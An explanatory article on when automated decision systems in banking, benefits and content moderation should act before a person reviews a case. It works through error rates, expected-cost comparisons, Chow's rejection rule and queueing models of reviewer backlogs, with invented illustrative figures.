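# Speed and error in high-stakes automated decisions: when may a system act before a person reviews the case?

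## What do decision latency, error rate and consistency measure?

An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a case, such as a payment, a benefit claim or a social media post, and decides what happens to it. Banks, insurers, public agencies, online platforms and carmakers use these systems because some cases, such as card payments, are too numerous for staff to review, and others need a decision before a person could review them. A bank has to stop a fraudulent transfer before the money leaves, and a car has to brake before anyone could confirm that the shape ahead is a pedestrian. But the software also blocks honest customers and sometimes brakes on an empty road, and a person who looked at the case first would have noticed some of these mistakes. Whether the system should act at once or wait for that person depends on how fast it is, how often it is wrong,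 and whether it treats similar cases alike.

The figures for decision latency, error rate and consistency depend heavily on where the measurement starts and what it counts, though people tend to quote each as a single figure.

### One payment, three clocks

When a customer orders a payment online, the bank's system gathers the amount, the recipient and the account's recent history. A model converts this input into a score that rises with the likelihood of fraud, and the system compares the score with a threshold that engineers fixed during testing. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026) describes an online-banking design that makes this comparison before the payment executes, and blocks the payment or requests verification if the score is above the threshold. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a design with two thresholds, which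 Deng considers closer to what financial institutions do. The system approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends those in between to an analyst, which is called escalation. If the system blocks a payment, the customer may complain, and the bank may release the money after an employee reviews the case.

Three clocks run during this sequence.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
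|---|---|---|
| Model's computing time | the model receives the prepared input | the model returns a score |
| Decision latency | the case arrives | the first decision takes effect |
| Time to final decision | the case arrives | the last decision takes effect, after any resubmission, correction or appeal |

The model's computing time is often a small part of decision latency. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) timed each stage of a money-laundering screen on simulated instant payments. The model took a median of 0.42 milliseconds and the whole process 2.71 milliseconds, mostly to fetch the account's history. The difference hardly matters here, because EU law gives banks ten seconds to complete an instant transfer in euros. That rule is a latency target, a limit that a law, contract or engineering team sets on decision latency.

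The difference is much larger at Meta. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for hijacked business advertising accounts. A language model gathers evidence by calling one tool after another to check details such as the age of the web domain in the advertisement, who created it, and how the account pays. The system then applies a separate set of learned rules and probabilities to reach a verdict. Gathering the evidence takes 175 seconds on average, while reaching the verdict takes 21 milliseconds, so quoting only the verdict time would understate the system's response time by a factor of more than 8,000.

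A system with a short decision latency can also take a long time to reach a final decision. *Decision Time*, an essay on the ethics of algorithmic speed (Susser, 2022), uses the example of content moderation. Platforms automated the removal of posts, but the software made many mistakes, users demanded a way to contest them, and the companies ended up building slow appeals procedures. Susser calls this displacement, because the careful work moves from the start of the process to the end. Anyone who times only the start sees a gain in efficiency.

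### Two kinds of error and one misleading percentage

A false positive occurs when the system acts (blocks, denies, removes, brakes) but should not have, and a false negative occurs when it should have acted but did not. For a given model, lowering the threshold for acting reduces false negatives but increases false positives. In fraud detection, for example, a lower threshold stops more fraud but also blocks more honest customers.

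Palma and colleagues' results give a small example of the trade-off between false positives and missed cases. They tested their system on hard cases that included 50 hijacked accounts, then added a minimum probability below which the system would not act. Recall, the share of hijacked accounts that the system finds, fell from 70% to 66%, while precision, the share of its actions that are right, rose from 40.7% to 44.6%. The system produced about ten fewer false positives and missed two more hijackings. A better model can improve this trade-off, but changing the decision-maker did not eliminate it here. Using learned rules instead of the language model to reach the verdict had a larger effect, removing 97 of the language model's 138 false positives but missing 13 of the 46 hijackings it had caught.

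Whether such an exchange is a good one depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which error counts don't measure. The counts are also easy to misread when the system is looking for something rare. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and that the system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate payments.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
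| System blocks | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| System lets through | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The system handles 97,920 payments correctly (900 + 97,020), an overall accuracy of 97.9%. Yet 1,980 of its 2,880 blocks, or 69%, stop legitimate payments. Overall accuracy is still high because legitimate payments that go through make up nearly all of the total. Even a useless system that never blocked anything would be 99% accurate.

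An error rate therefore needs a stated denominator. In the example, the system blocks 2% of legitimate payments, but 69% of its blocks and about 0.1% of its approvals are wrong. Deng defines risk per action, as in the last two figures, and lets an organisation set separate limits for the share of legitimate payments among blocked ones and the share of fraud among approved ones. This suits the question of when a machine may act alone, because the same system can be fit to approve payments without supervision but unfit to block them.

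The wrong share of blocks follows from three numbers. If p is the share of fraud, r the share of fraud that the system catches and f the share of legitimate payments that it blocks, then

wrong share of blocks = (1 − p)f / [pr + (1 − p)f].

As p shrinks, the wrong share approaches 100% unless f shrinks with it, and real values of p lie far below 1%. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), about 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards from the EU and the wider European Economic Area were fraudulent, or 0.015%. For remote card payments, mostly online purchases, the figure was 0.068%. With the system in the example, 97% of blocks would be wrong at the remote rate and more than 99% at the overall rate. For half of its blocks to be right at the overall rate, the system could stop no more than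 about one legitimate payment in 7,400. These rates count only fraud that went through, so the share among attempted payments, which a screening system faces, is presumably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for most blocks to be right.

All of this assumes that someone knows which payments were fraudulent, but nobody does at the moment of decision. Deng points out that people find out later, through investigations, customer disputes and chargebacks (reversals of card payments), and that the decisions themselves affect what they find out. For instance, a blocked payment never leads to a dispute over stolen money. He also proves that any set of past records fits two possibilities equally well, one in which all of today's automated decisions are right and one in which all are wrong. To say anything about today's error rate, an organisation has to assume something about how fast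 fraud changes.

Missing records also bias the count by making false negatives look rarer than they are. In Abolfadl's simulation, a criminal payment counts as confirmed only if an older set of rules flagged it and an investigator agreed. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments received a confirmed label, and those the old rules missed were recorded as legitimate. The percentage results from his simulation's design, but the mechanism is real.

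### Where the reviewer stands

A person can enter the sequence at different points, which gives three arrangements.

Under **review before action**, a person examines the case before the decision takes effect, so decision latency includes the wait for a free reviewer and the time the reviewer needs. Deng's middle band works this way. Under **review after action**, the decision takes effect at once and a person examines it later, either always or only when someone complains. Decision latency then includes only the machine's time, but the time to final decision lasts until the reviewer finishes. In the meantime, a person whose account the system wrongly froze bears the consequences. With **no review**, nobody looks at the individual case, and the machine's decision is normally final.

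One organisation can use several arrangements side by side. Palma and colleagues report that Meta's system settles routine cases of suspected hijacking by itself, and that a human reviewer remains only for some managed accounts, where a false positive would do the most damage to a business. Susser describes a more contentious case, which the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered in 2021. Facebook's ordinary moderation, a mix of software and people, took down many posts that its own rules allowed, and users could contest a removal only afterwards. For politicians, celebrities and other prominent users, the company had a separate programme, XCheck, which left a suspect post up while better-trained employees examined it.

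This distinction differs from the one between prevention and punishment, though the two are easy to confuse. A bank prevents a loss when it halts a suspicious transfer, and it punishes fraud when it closes the fraudster's account a month later. A person may or may not review the case before either step. In practice, the two questions often come up together because preventing a loss within seconds leaves no time for a person to review the case.

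### Consistency and accuracy

A system is consistent if it gives similar cases similar results. One can check this with only two similar cases, or by running the same case twice. Checking accuracy, or whether the results are right, requires an outside standard, which may be hard to get. Palma and colleagues used the verdicts of in-house specialists as their standard, but trained outside reviewers matched those verdicts in only 84% of the hard cases.

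Consistency and accuracy do not guarantee each other. A rule that blocks every large payment to a new recipient is perfectly consistent, but it wrongly blocks everyone who pays a deposit to a new landlord. This is a correlated error, the same mistake repeated in every case that shares a feature. A team of human reviewers might make fewer mistakes overall but still disagree about two identical deposits, depending on who reviewed each one. This unwanted variation is called noise. Consistency may have other merits, such as predictability, but it is not evidence that the decisions are correct.

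Software can also decide the same case differently after a routine change. Abolfadl converted one of his models to another file format, as engineers often do when they move a model between programs. The new format rounded numbers more coarsely, and the average score changed by less than one ten-millionth. But the threshold for flagging a payment was also very low, at about 0.0004, and many payments had scores close to it. Of 303,129 test payments, 774 received a different decision, all of them newly flagged, and alerts rose by 12%. Abolfadl kept the original format, and he argues that engineers should treat such a conversion as a change of model until they have measured its effect.

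### Evidence that arrives late and answers that go stale

So far speed and error have appeared as separate measurements. Susser's essay is useful because it shows how the one affects the other. He distinguishes four dimensions of algorithmic speed:

- Duration is how much time it takes to reach a judgment.
- Timing is when the system intervenes in the activity that it judges, before the harm or after it.
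- Frequency is how often the system judges. A lender that once updated a credit score about monthly can now adjust it after every purchase, which leaves the borrower less time to make up for a misstep.
- Lived time is how the people concerned experience all this.

Susser calls his remarks on lived time speculative, but later work is relevant to them. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) studies the automated triage of visa applications in Canada. It contrasts the government's impact assessment, which rated the effect on individuals as moderate or even minimal, with applicants' accounts of long, uncertain waits that shaped major life decisions. The triage shortened the wait most for applications it classed as routine, and an average processing time would not show that difference or the effect of waiting on applicants' lives.

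Duration bears most directly on error. The activities that a system judges take time, and Susser argues that the information needed to judge them "might not exist at the time of decision". He imagines a tweet in which the sender curses the recipient and threatens to kill him. Taken alone, the tweet reads as a threat, and a filter that removes it within a second has interpreted it reasonably. Later posts reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. No improvement to the model would have helped, because the posts that explain the joke did not exist yet. Removing the tweet may even prevent them from appearing, since it can end the conversation.

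Susser does not claim that waiting always works. Friends rely on what they already know about each other and may never write the explanation down. If the threat is real, waiting also leaves the target exposed.

Delay can also make a correct decision wrong, as Lin and Wang (2026) show in *StreamDecisionBench*, a test of language models that make decisions continuously. In one scenario, a call centre has to pause its recorder while a customer reads out card details. An instruction to pause may be correct when the model starts computing but arrive too late, after the customer has read out half the number. Lin and Wang therefore measure in-force accuracy, the share of time during which the decision in effect is correct. They attribute each moment of error to judgment (the model misread the current situation), latency (the model was right about a situation that has passed), or both.

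Delay reduces the share of time for which a correct decision is in force. If the right decision changes K − 1 times over T seconds, and a flawless model always takes L seconds to answer, that share is 1 − KL/T, provided L is shorter than every interval between changes. The test's two-minute streams contain about 23 such intervals on average, so with a one-second delay, even a flawless model has no correct decision in force for about 19% of the time. OpenAI's Astra, at a low reasoning setting, gave the correct decision in 99.9% of cases when response time was not counted, but scored 49.5% when it was. Jev, a commercial model that answers in 0.23 seconds, was right in only 62.4% of cases without the time measure but scored 58.5% with it. The streams are synthetic, and the scores are averages over situations that update every half second to every eight seconds. A delay of this length would not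 matter for a benefit claim, whose facts may stay the same for months.

Delay thus reduces error when evidence is still coming in, and increases it when the situation changes faster than the decision-maker can respond. Both conditions apply to an instant payment, because the dispute that would reveal the fraud comes only after the ten seconds have run out and the money has gone.

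## When is waiting for a reviewer worth the delay?

Instant payments go through too quickly for a person to review them, but many other decisions can wait for a reviewer. A bank that suspects a thief is emptying a customer's account can immediately hold all outgoing payments, or let them continue until an employee has reviewed the case. An agency that doubts a benefit claim can stop the payments, or keep paying while a caseworker checks the file. Acting first harms people the system wrongly suspects, while waiting lets any theft or overpayment continue. One way to choose is to compare the expected harm of each option, calculated by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

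### The comparison for one case

Suppose that a system proposes an action, and that p is the chance that the action is wrong. If the system acts at once and is wrong, the person suffers some harm that no correction can repair, K, and further harm of h per hour until someone corrects the mistake after T hours. A correct action taken at once costs nothing. The expected cost of acting first is therefore

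p(K + hT).

Waiting costs money and time. The organisation pays for the review, c, whether or not the action was right. If the action was right, which has probability 1 − p, the harm that it would have prevented continues at d per hour for the W hours until the reviewer decides. The reviewer may also approve a wrong action, which then does as much damage as if nobody had looked. If e is the chance of that, the expected cost of waiting is

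c + (1 − p)dW + e(K + hT).

Acting first is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second.

The chance e is a share of all reviewed cases, so it can't exceed p. If p is 0.1 and e is 0.05, the reviewer misses half of the wrong actions. The difference p − e is the chance that the review catches a mistake, and waiting is cheaper when

(p − e)(K + hT) > c + (1 − p)dW.

The left side is the harm that the review prevents, and the right side is the burden of the review and the delay. If the reviewer catches no errors, the left side is zero.

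### Two invented cases

All the figures below are invented.

| | Payment hold | Benefit cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the action is wrong | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| K, irreparable harm | £0 | £3,000 |
| h, further harm per hour | £2 | £5 |
| T, hours until correction | 24 | 1,440 |
| c, cost of review | £5 | £40 |
| W, hours of waiting | 4 | 240 |
| d, hourly harm of not acting when the action was right | £100 | £0.50 |
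| e, chance that a wrong action survives review | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Expected cost of acting first** | **£14** | **£1,020** |
| **Expected cost of waiting** | **£287** | **£658** |

For the payment hold, acting first costs 0.3 × £48, or about £14. Waiting costs £5 for the review, £280 for the theft that continues in the meantime (0.7 × £100 × 4) and £2.40 for wrong holds that the reviewer approves. For the benefit cut-off, acting first costs 0.1 × £10,200, or £1,020. Waiting costs £40 for the review, £108 for overpayments and £510 for wrong cut-offs that the reviewer approves.

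The system that places holds may act before a person reviews the case, even though it is wrong three times in ten, because a wrong hold does £48 of harm while a thief takes £100 an hour. The system that cuts off payments is wrong only once in ten times, but it should wait for a reviewer because a wrong cut-off does £10,200 of harm, while ten days of overpayment cost only £120.

The result for the bank holds across a wide range of accuracy. With the other figures fixed, the bank should act first until about 91% of its holds are wrong. If the same costs applied to the card-payment example in the previous section, acting first would be justified when 69% of the system's blocks were wrong, but not when 97% were. The result depends much more on the length of the wait. If an employee could look at the account within six minutes, waiting would be better for the bank too. For the agency, acting first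 would become the better choice only if the wait exceeded about six weeks. Both calculations treat the wait, W, as fixed, although in practice it grows with the reviewers' workload.

### What the simple form leaves out

The reviewer can also cancel an action that was justified. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that organisations record these mistakes separately from the machine errors that reviewers correct, the errors that they accept, and the cases that they pass on because the evidence is ambiguous. Wrong cancellations can change whether the agency should wait. Suppose that each wrongly cancelled cut-off leads to another year of overpayment, at a cost of £4,380. If this happened in 5% of all reviewed cases, waiting would cost £877 and would still be cheaper than acting. At 9%, waiting would cost about £1,052, and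 the agency should act first.

The form also assumes that harm builds up steadily. An instant transfer to a thief loses the whole sum at once, so a second hour of delay adds no harm, while a wrong benefit cut-off may do little damage until the rent is due. Using T also assumes that the error is eventually corrected, but a claimant who doesn't know how to appeal may bear the loss permanently.

Finally, a review can be worth more than the harm it prevents in that one case. A reviewer who notices a correlated error can protect everyone else it would affect. Reviews also show how often the system is wrong. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a system that learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the case to an expert. Their rule sends more cases to experts while evidence is scarce, and adjusts its threshold as the experts' backlog changes.

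### Reversibility

Together, K, h and T describe reversibility, or how much of the harm of a wrong decision disappears when someone corrects it. The payment hold is almost fully reversible. The benefit cut-off may be less reversible than it looks in the agency's records. A clerk can restore the claim and pay the arrears, but the money may come too late for a tenant who has lost a home.

Recent work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, deals with the same gap. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that organisations describe undo "at the level of consequence", because restoring a file on one computer does not retract a version already sent out. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by their declared means of recovery, and its software asks for approval by default in three of them. The paper considers reversibility alongside severity and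 confidence, not instead of them. The formula supports this, because a wrong hold still costs £48 even if anyone can undo it, and p determines how often the bank pays that cost.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on automated software security, ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for letting a machine act alone. Another is the time available for the decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. When that ratio is below one, nobody can approve the individual action in time, so the organisation must either let the machine act or not automate the action.

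A stricter approach doesn't try to quantify irreversible harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a rule that an agent always asks a person before taking an irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a purchase, however confident it is. *Metis AI* (2026) justifies such caution on the grounds that an irreversible act removes the option of deciding differently later, and that a one-off expected-value calculation gives this loss too little weight.

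The strict rule works well for purchases, because delaying a purchase by an hour rarely hurts anyone. It works badly when the harm from waiting is also irreversible. Money that leaves an account during a four-hour review may never come back, and a collision that happens while a car waits for approval to brake can't be undone. Asking a person first is then no longer the cautious option, because K belongs on both sides of the comparison.

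### Where the comparison comes from

The problem of when to stop gathering evidence took its modern form during the Second World War. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* retells how a US Navy captain objected to how statisticians compared two projectile designs. They fixed the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, although an experienced officer might see after a few hundred that one design was clearly better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, who worked for the government's Statistical Research Group, could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

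Wald's answer was to decide after each observation whether to make another. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a plan that accumulates cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. In Coleman's version, q is the current probability that the first of two hypotheses is true, L₀ is the loss from wrongly accepting the first, L₁ is the loss from wrongly accepting the second, and c is the cost of one more observation. The lowest expected loss is

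J(q) = min{(1 − q)L₀, qL₁, c + E[J(q′)]},

where q′ is the probability after the next observation and E stands for the average over what that observation might reveal. The best policy is to accept the first hypothesis when q is high, accept the second when q is low, and keep observing in between. Dearer observations narrow the middle band. In Coleman's numerical example, doubling their cost shrank it from 0.35–0.57 to 0.41–0.54. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that, for a choice between two precisely specified hypotheses, no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

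Wald's method lets a reviewer gather evidence in steps, whereas the single-case formula treats a review as one step with a fixed cost. A caseworker could ask for one bank statement, and request a second document only if the first left room for doubt. The method also answers part of the objection in *Metis AI*, because the last term in the equation counts the value of keeping the decision open. The objection still holds against expected-cost calculations that consider only today's choice.

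The option of declining to decide comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognition as minimising expected risk, with weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each decision, including rejection. A machine could therefore reject a damaged character when the penalty for doing so was lower than the expected penalty for misreading it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class form of what is now called Chow's rule. If the penalty for rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine decides only when one class has a probability above 80%.

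When the reviewer is perfect and waiting adds no cost, the single-case formula reduces to Chow's rule: the system acts when p is below c/(K + hT). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that, with accurate probabilities, this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. If a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, the system should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

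Leaving out the delay can reverse the decision. In the payment case, waiting for a reviewer is the wrong choice because the thief is expected to take £280 during the wait. Chow's rule leaves out that loss and would send the account to a reviewer, because a review costs £5 and acting costs £14.

### A rule for reviewers who make mistakes

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, extend the comparison to two kinds of error and a reviewer who can be wrong. Their model uses weather and flow data to estimate whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States, is above 18°C each day, warm enough to harm salmon. Their illustrative scenario assigns a loss of one unit to a review, three to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. With a perfect reviewer, the rule sends a "safe" verdict for review if its chance of being wrong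 exceeds 1%, but a "warm" verdict only if that chance exceeds 33%.

For a reviewer who is right with probability a, the expected cost of escalation becomes

review cost + (1 − a)[q × cost of a miss + (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm],

where q is now the probability that the day is warm. This counts the reviewer's mistakes in both directions, including the wrongly cancelled action that the simple form omits. The rule sends a case to the reviewer if this sum is lower than the expected cost of the machine's verdict.

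Yu and colleagues also prove that escalation makes the final decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the escalated cases. In their test, the break-even point was 93.05%. The simulation results were consistent with this. The model alone was right on 92.7% of days, while reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy to 91.3% and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The break-even point was high because the rule escalates cases in which an error would be expensive, and the model was usually right about those.

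Review can reduce costs even when it lowers accuracy. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 84.2%, but the cost was 1.56 units a day, against about 2.6 for the unreviewed model, because the reviewers still caught some of the misses that cost 100 units each. The same model with no reviewer and a decision threshold adjusted to the costs had a lower cost of 0.60 units a day. An organisation should therefore try a better threshold before it pays for poor review.

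The break-even point depends on the use. In the invented benefit case, waiting is worth the delay if the reviewer catches about 15% of the wrong cut-offs and never cancels a justified one. Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers who erred at random. Real reviewers may err most on the hard cases that reach them, so an organisation has to measure their accuracy rather than assume it.

### Wrong probabilities

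The comparison needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the cases to which the system assigns a 10% chance of error should turn out wrong. Suppose the benefit agency believes p is 2% when it is really 10%, and its reviewers catch half of the mistakes. It would estimate the cost of acting at £204 and the cost of waiting at £260, so it would cut people off before review. The true costs are £1,020 and £658, so the false estimate adds £362 to the expected cost of every case.

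This weakness has been known since at least 2000, when *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated cases such as loan applications and hotel bookings. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy (80%) was close to its real accuracy (78%), but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Newer models may do better, but within the families tested, larger models were not reliably better calibrated.

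Telling a model the costs helped most when it also reasoned at greater length. With both changes, GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, made almost no mistakes after training on worked examples of the cost calculation, as long as the prompt stated how reliable the prediction was. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

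A well-calibrated model can become unreliable in a new setting. On the original river, Chow's rule had a lower loss than Yu and colleagues' more elaborate estimate of risk (0.42 against 0.57 units a day). On ten other river stations, the model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but Chow's rule escalated only 8% to 36% of cases and never had the lowest loss. A separate check flagged the new data as unfamiliar and sent every case to review. This policy had the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations, assuming an unlimited number of reviewers who made no mistakes.

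Organisations can estimate p by auditing samples, but small samples provide little evidence about rare mistakes. Lonkar stresses that zero observed errors do not prove zero risk. If an agency checks 100 randomly chosen cut-offs and finds no mistake, the error rate could still be about 3% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). At £10,200 per mistake, that would average roughly £300 a case. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on Wald's test to make such audits cheaper. Its procedure chooses whether an AI system, a person or both should check the next item, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than the better of the people-only and AI-only approaches. The procedure tests whether the error rate in a whole population is acceptable, so it can help estimate p but can't be used to decide a single claim.

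### Whose costs, and at what price?

The person who fills in the table often doesn't bear the harm. In the benefit case, h is ten times d, which assumes that losing the money hurts a claimant far more than overpaying it hurts the agency. An agency that counted only the unpaid benefit would set K to zero and h to £0.50. It would then calculate a cost of £72 for acting and £184 for waiting, so it would stop payments before review, even though the system and the reviewers hadn't changed. Lonkar argues that organisations should fix such weights before they look at test results. That prevents them from choosing weights to suit a preferred answer, but it doesn't give claimants a say.

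Some harms, such as an eviction or a false accusation of fraud, have no obvious price, but the formula can still be used by judging whether the harm exceeds a threshold. With the other figures unchanged, review before action is cheaper for the agency if a wrong cut-off does more than £2,960 of harm. People can agree that losing a home exceeds that without giving it an exact value. For the payment hold, the threshold is £1,140, so the bank might reasonably ask a reviewer first when the customer is about to complete a house purchase.

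An expected-cost calculation adds up gains and losses across people and ignores who bears them. It therefore doesn't answer someone who thinks an agency may not knowingly impose certain harms on innocent people to save money, whatever the total. Such limits have to come from outside the calculation, and the law supplies some of them through its own balancing test.

### A temporary hold as a third option

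The choice so far has been between acting until someone complains and doing nothing until a reviewer decides. An organisation can also act at once and send every case straight to a reviewer, so that a wrong action lasts only W hours unless the reviewer approves it. If no irreparable harm occurs during the wait, the expected cost is about

c + phW + e(K + hT).

For the payment case this gives £5 + £2.40 + £2.40, or about £10, less than either £14 or £287. The hold stops the thief at once, and an honest customer waits four hours instead of 24. A bank can also delay the transfer itself. *When Agents Act Unwatched* mentions cancellation windows, during which a transaction can still be called off.

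A hold differs from review before action only in who bears the harm while the reviewer works. It costs less when ph is less than (1 − p)d. These are £0.60 and £70 an hour for the payment, but £0.50 and £0.45 an hour for the benefit. Suspending the benefit during review would therefore cost about £670, compared with £658 for continuing to pay it. If ten days without money made the claimant miss a rent payment, and this caused even a tenth of the irreparable harm, the suspension would cost about £700.

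## How does a queue change the speed and quality of human review?

Cases wait while reviewers work through earlier ones, so the wait depends on how many cases the system sends them. If an agency escalates more cases out of caution, all of them wait longer, and reviewers may check each one less carefully.

### Why waits rise steeply near capacity

Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' time that incoming cases take up. One reviewer who needs ten minutes per case on average can handle six an hour, so utilisation is 80% when 4.8 cases arrive an hour. Cases can still wait at 80% because they arrive irregularly, and a reviewer can't use idle minutes in the morning to get ahead on cases that arrive in the afternoon. No case would wait if one arrived exactly every 12.5 minutes and each took exactly ten.

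The simplest queue model has one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If ρ is utilisation, the mean wait before a review starts is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × mean review time.

If reviews take ten minutes, the average wait before one starts is 40 minutes at 80% utilisation, 90 at 90% and 190 at 95%. Less than one extra case an hour raises utilisation from 80% to 95%. The share of time the reviewer has free to clear a backlog is 1 − ρ, where ρ is utilisation. If an extra hour of work arrives at once, a reviewer at 80% utilisation needs about five hours to catch up, and one at 95% needs about 20.

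The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula extends this to any pattern of review times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write it as

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time,

where c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 1 for the exponential distribution and 0 if all reviews take equally long. In the table, the average review always takes ten minutes.

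| Utilisation | All reviews take 10 minutes | Exponential review times | Nine in ten take 5 minutes, one takes 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 min | 40 min | 65 min |
| 90% | 45 min | 90 min | 146 min |
| 95% | 95 min | 190 min | 309 min |

Variable review times lengthen the wait because long reviews hold up many cases. In the last column, one review in ten is long, but these reviews take up 55% of the reviewer's working time. A case that arrives while the reviewer is busy has therefore probably arrived during a long review. Bursts of arrivals, for example before a deadline, lengthen the wait further.

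Teams do better because a case goes to whichever reviewer is free first. With exponential review times and five reviewers sharing one queue, the mean wait is about 5.5 minutes at 80% utilisation but 35 minutes at 95%. *SARC* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents, uses the formula for teams to test whether human oversight can work. If the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action, escalation comes too late. The organisation must then add reviewers, escalate fewer cases or forbid that kind of action. The design also requires that an action count as denied if no reviewer can get to it in time.

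At 100% utilisation or more, the backlog grows without limit. Suppose the benefit agency in the previous section escalates 10% more cases than its caseworkers can review. The backlog then grows by a tenth of a week's work each week. After about 14 months, a new case waits more than six weeks, the point at which cutting off payments before review became cheaper.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-loss fields, caps the time reviewers spend on cases to protect them from overload. The paper proves that their load never exceeds the cap, however many cases arrive. The cap helps keep each review thorough, but it doesn't shorten the queue. If the weekly cap is 100 hours and the organisation admits 110 hours of work every week, the backlog grows by ten hours a week.

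### Which cases should reach a reviewer?

An organisation that can't review everything has to choose. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a system that gives each case a risk score and escalates it if the score reaches a threshold. The single-case rule puts a fixed price on a review, but here each review also delays other cases. The system should therefore escalate a case only if

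expected cost of the machine's decision ≥ review fee + V(q + 1) − V(q),

where q is the number of cases already with the reviewers and V(q) is the lowest expected future cost from that point on. The difference V(q + 1) − V(q) is the price of a place in the queue.

Sending a case to review causes more delay as the queue grows, so the threshold for review should rise with the backlog. When reviewers are idle, the system can send them any doubtful case, but when they are far behind, it should send only the riskiest. Wang and Rachev skim over a key step in their proof of this pattern, but Saketos and colleagues establish it in a separate model. Under this rule, whether a person reviews a given payment depends on how busy the reviewers are when it arrives.

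The threshold should also respond to drift, a decline in the model's reliability. After drift, the same score indicates greater danger, which is a reason to escalate more cases. But the organisation can also expect more dangerous cases to follow, which is a reason to save reviewers' time for them. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the added danger outweighs the added pressure on reviewers for every case, even the safest.

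This condition is hard to meet. In the paper's simulation, a case with a risk score of zero causes no loss with or without drift, so the condition could hold only if drift never made reviewers' time more valuable. The threshold fell in the simulation anyway, which suggests the result holds in more cases than the proof covers.

Wang and Rachev suppose that a safety rule sets the highest risk the machine may handle alone. They then calculate how many cases a day people must review, averaged over normal periods and periods of drift. If that average exceeds the reviewers' capacity, no threshold can both keep the queue from growing forever and satisfy the safety rule.

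The proof shows that the queue stays finite, but it can still grow very long. For example, suppose people must review 40 cases a day normally and 200 during drift, and the model drifts on one day in five. The average is 72 cases a day, more than the 48 that one reviewer can handle. Two reviewers are enough in the long run, but a drift that lasts ten working days leaves 1,040 cases unreviewed, nearly 11 days' work for the two of them.

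Wang and Rachev also simulated a content moderation service with ten posts a minute and five reviewers who never made mistakes. A threshold that responded to both backlog and drift lowered the total cost by 55% compared with a fixed threshold. However, the fixed threshold was a weak baseline. It left an average of only 0.22 cases waiting or under review, so the five reviewers must have been idle more than 95% of the time. A lower fixed threshold would presumably have done better. A threshold that responded only to the backlog is a fairer comparison. Responding to drift as well lowered the total cost by just 3.5%, but it cut the rate of severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

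### Learning from reviewers who are behind

These rules assume that the organisation knows how reliable the model is at each risk score. Usually it has to learn this from its reviewers' verdicts, which a backlog delays. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds congestion to this learning problem. In its model, moderators see only the posts that the algorithm sends them, and the queue delays their verdicts.

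Saketos and colleagues use a rule that escalates more cases while evidence is scarce. They compare it with an ideal policy that knows the model's accuracy from the start. They prove that the rule's extra loss over T cases grows at most roughly with the square root of T, so the extra loss per case shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case.

They then tested the rule on real answers from language models, with a simulated queue and experts who were always right. A simpler version that relied on the average accuracy observed so far did poorly. If the model's first few answers of some kind happened to be right, the system stopped escalating such answers and so never detected that later ones were wrong.

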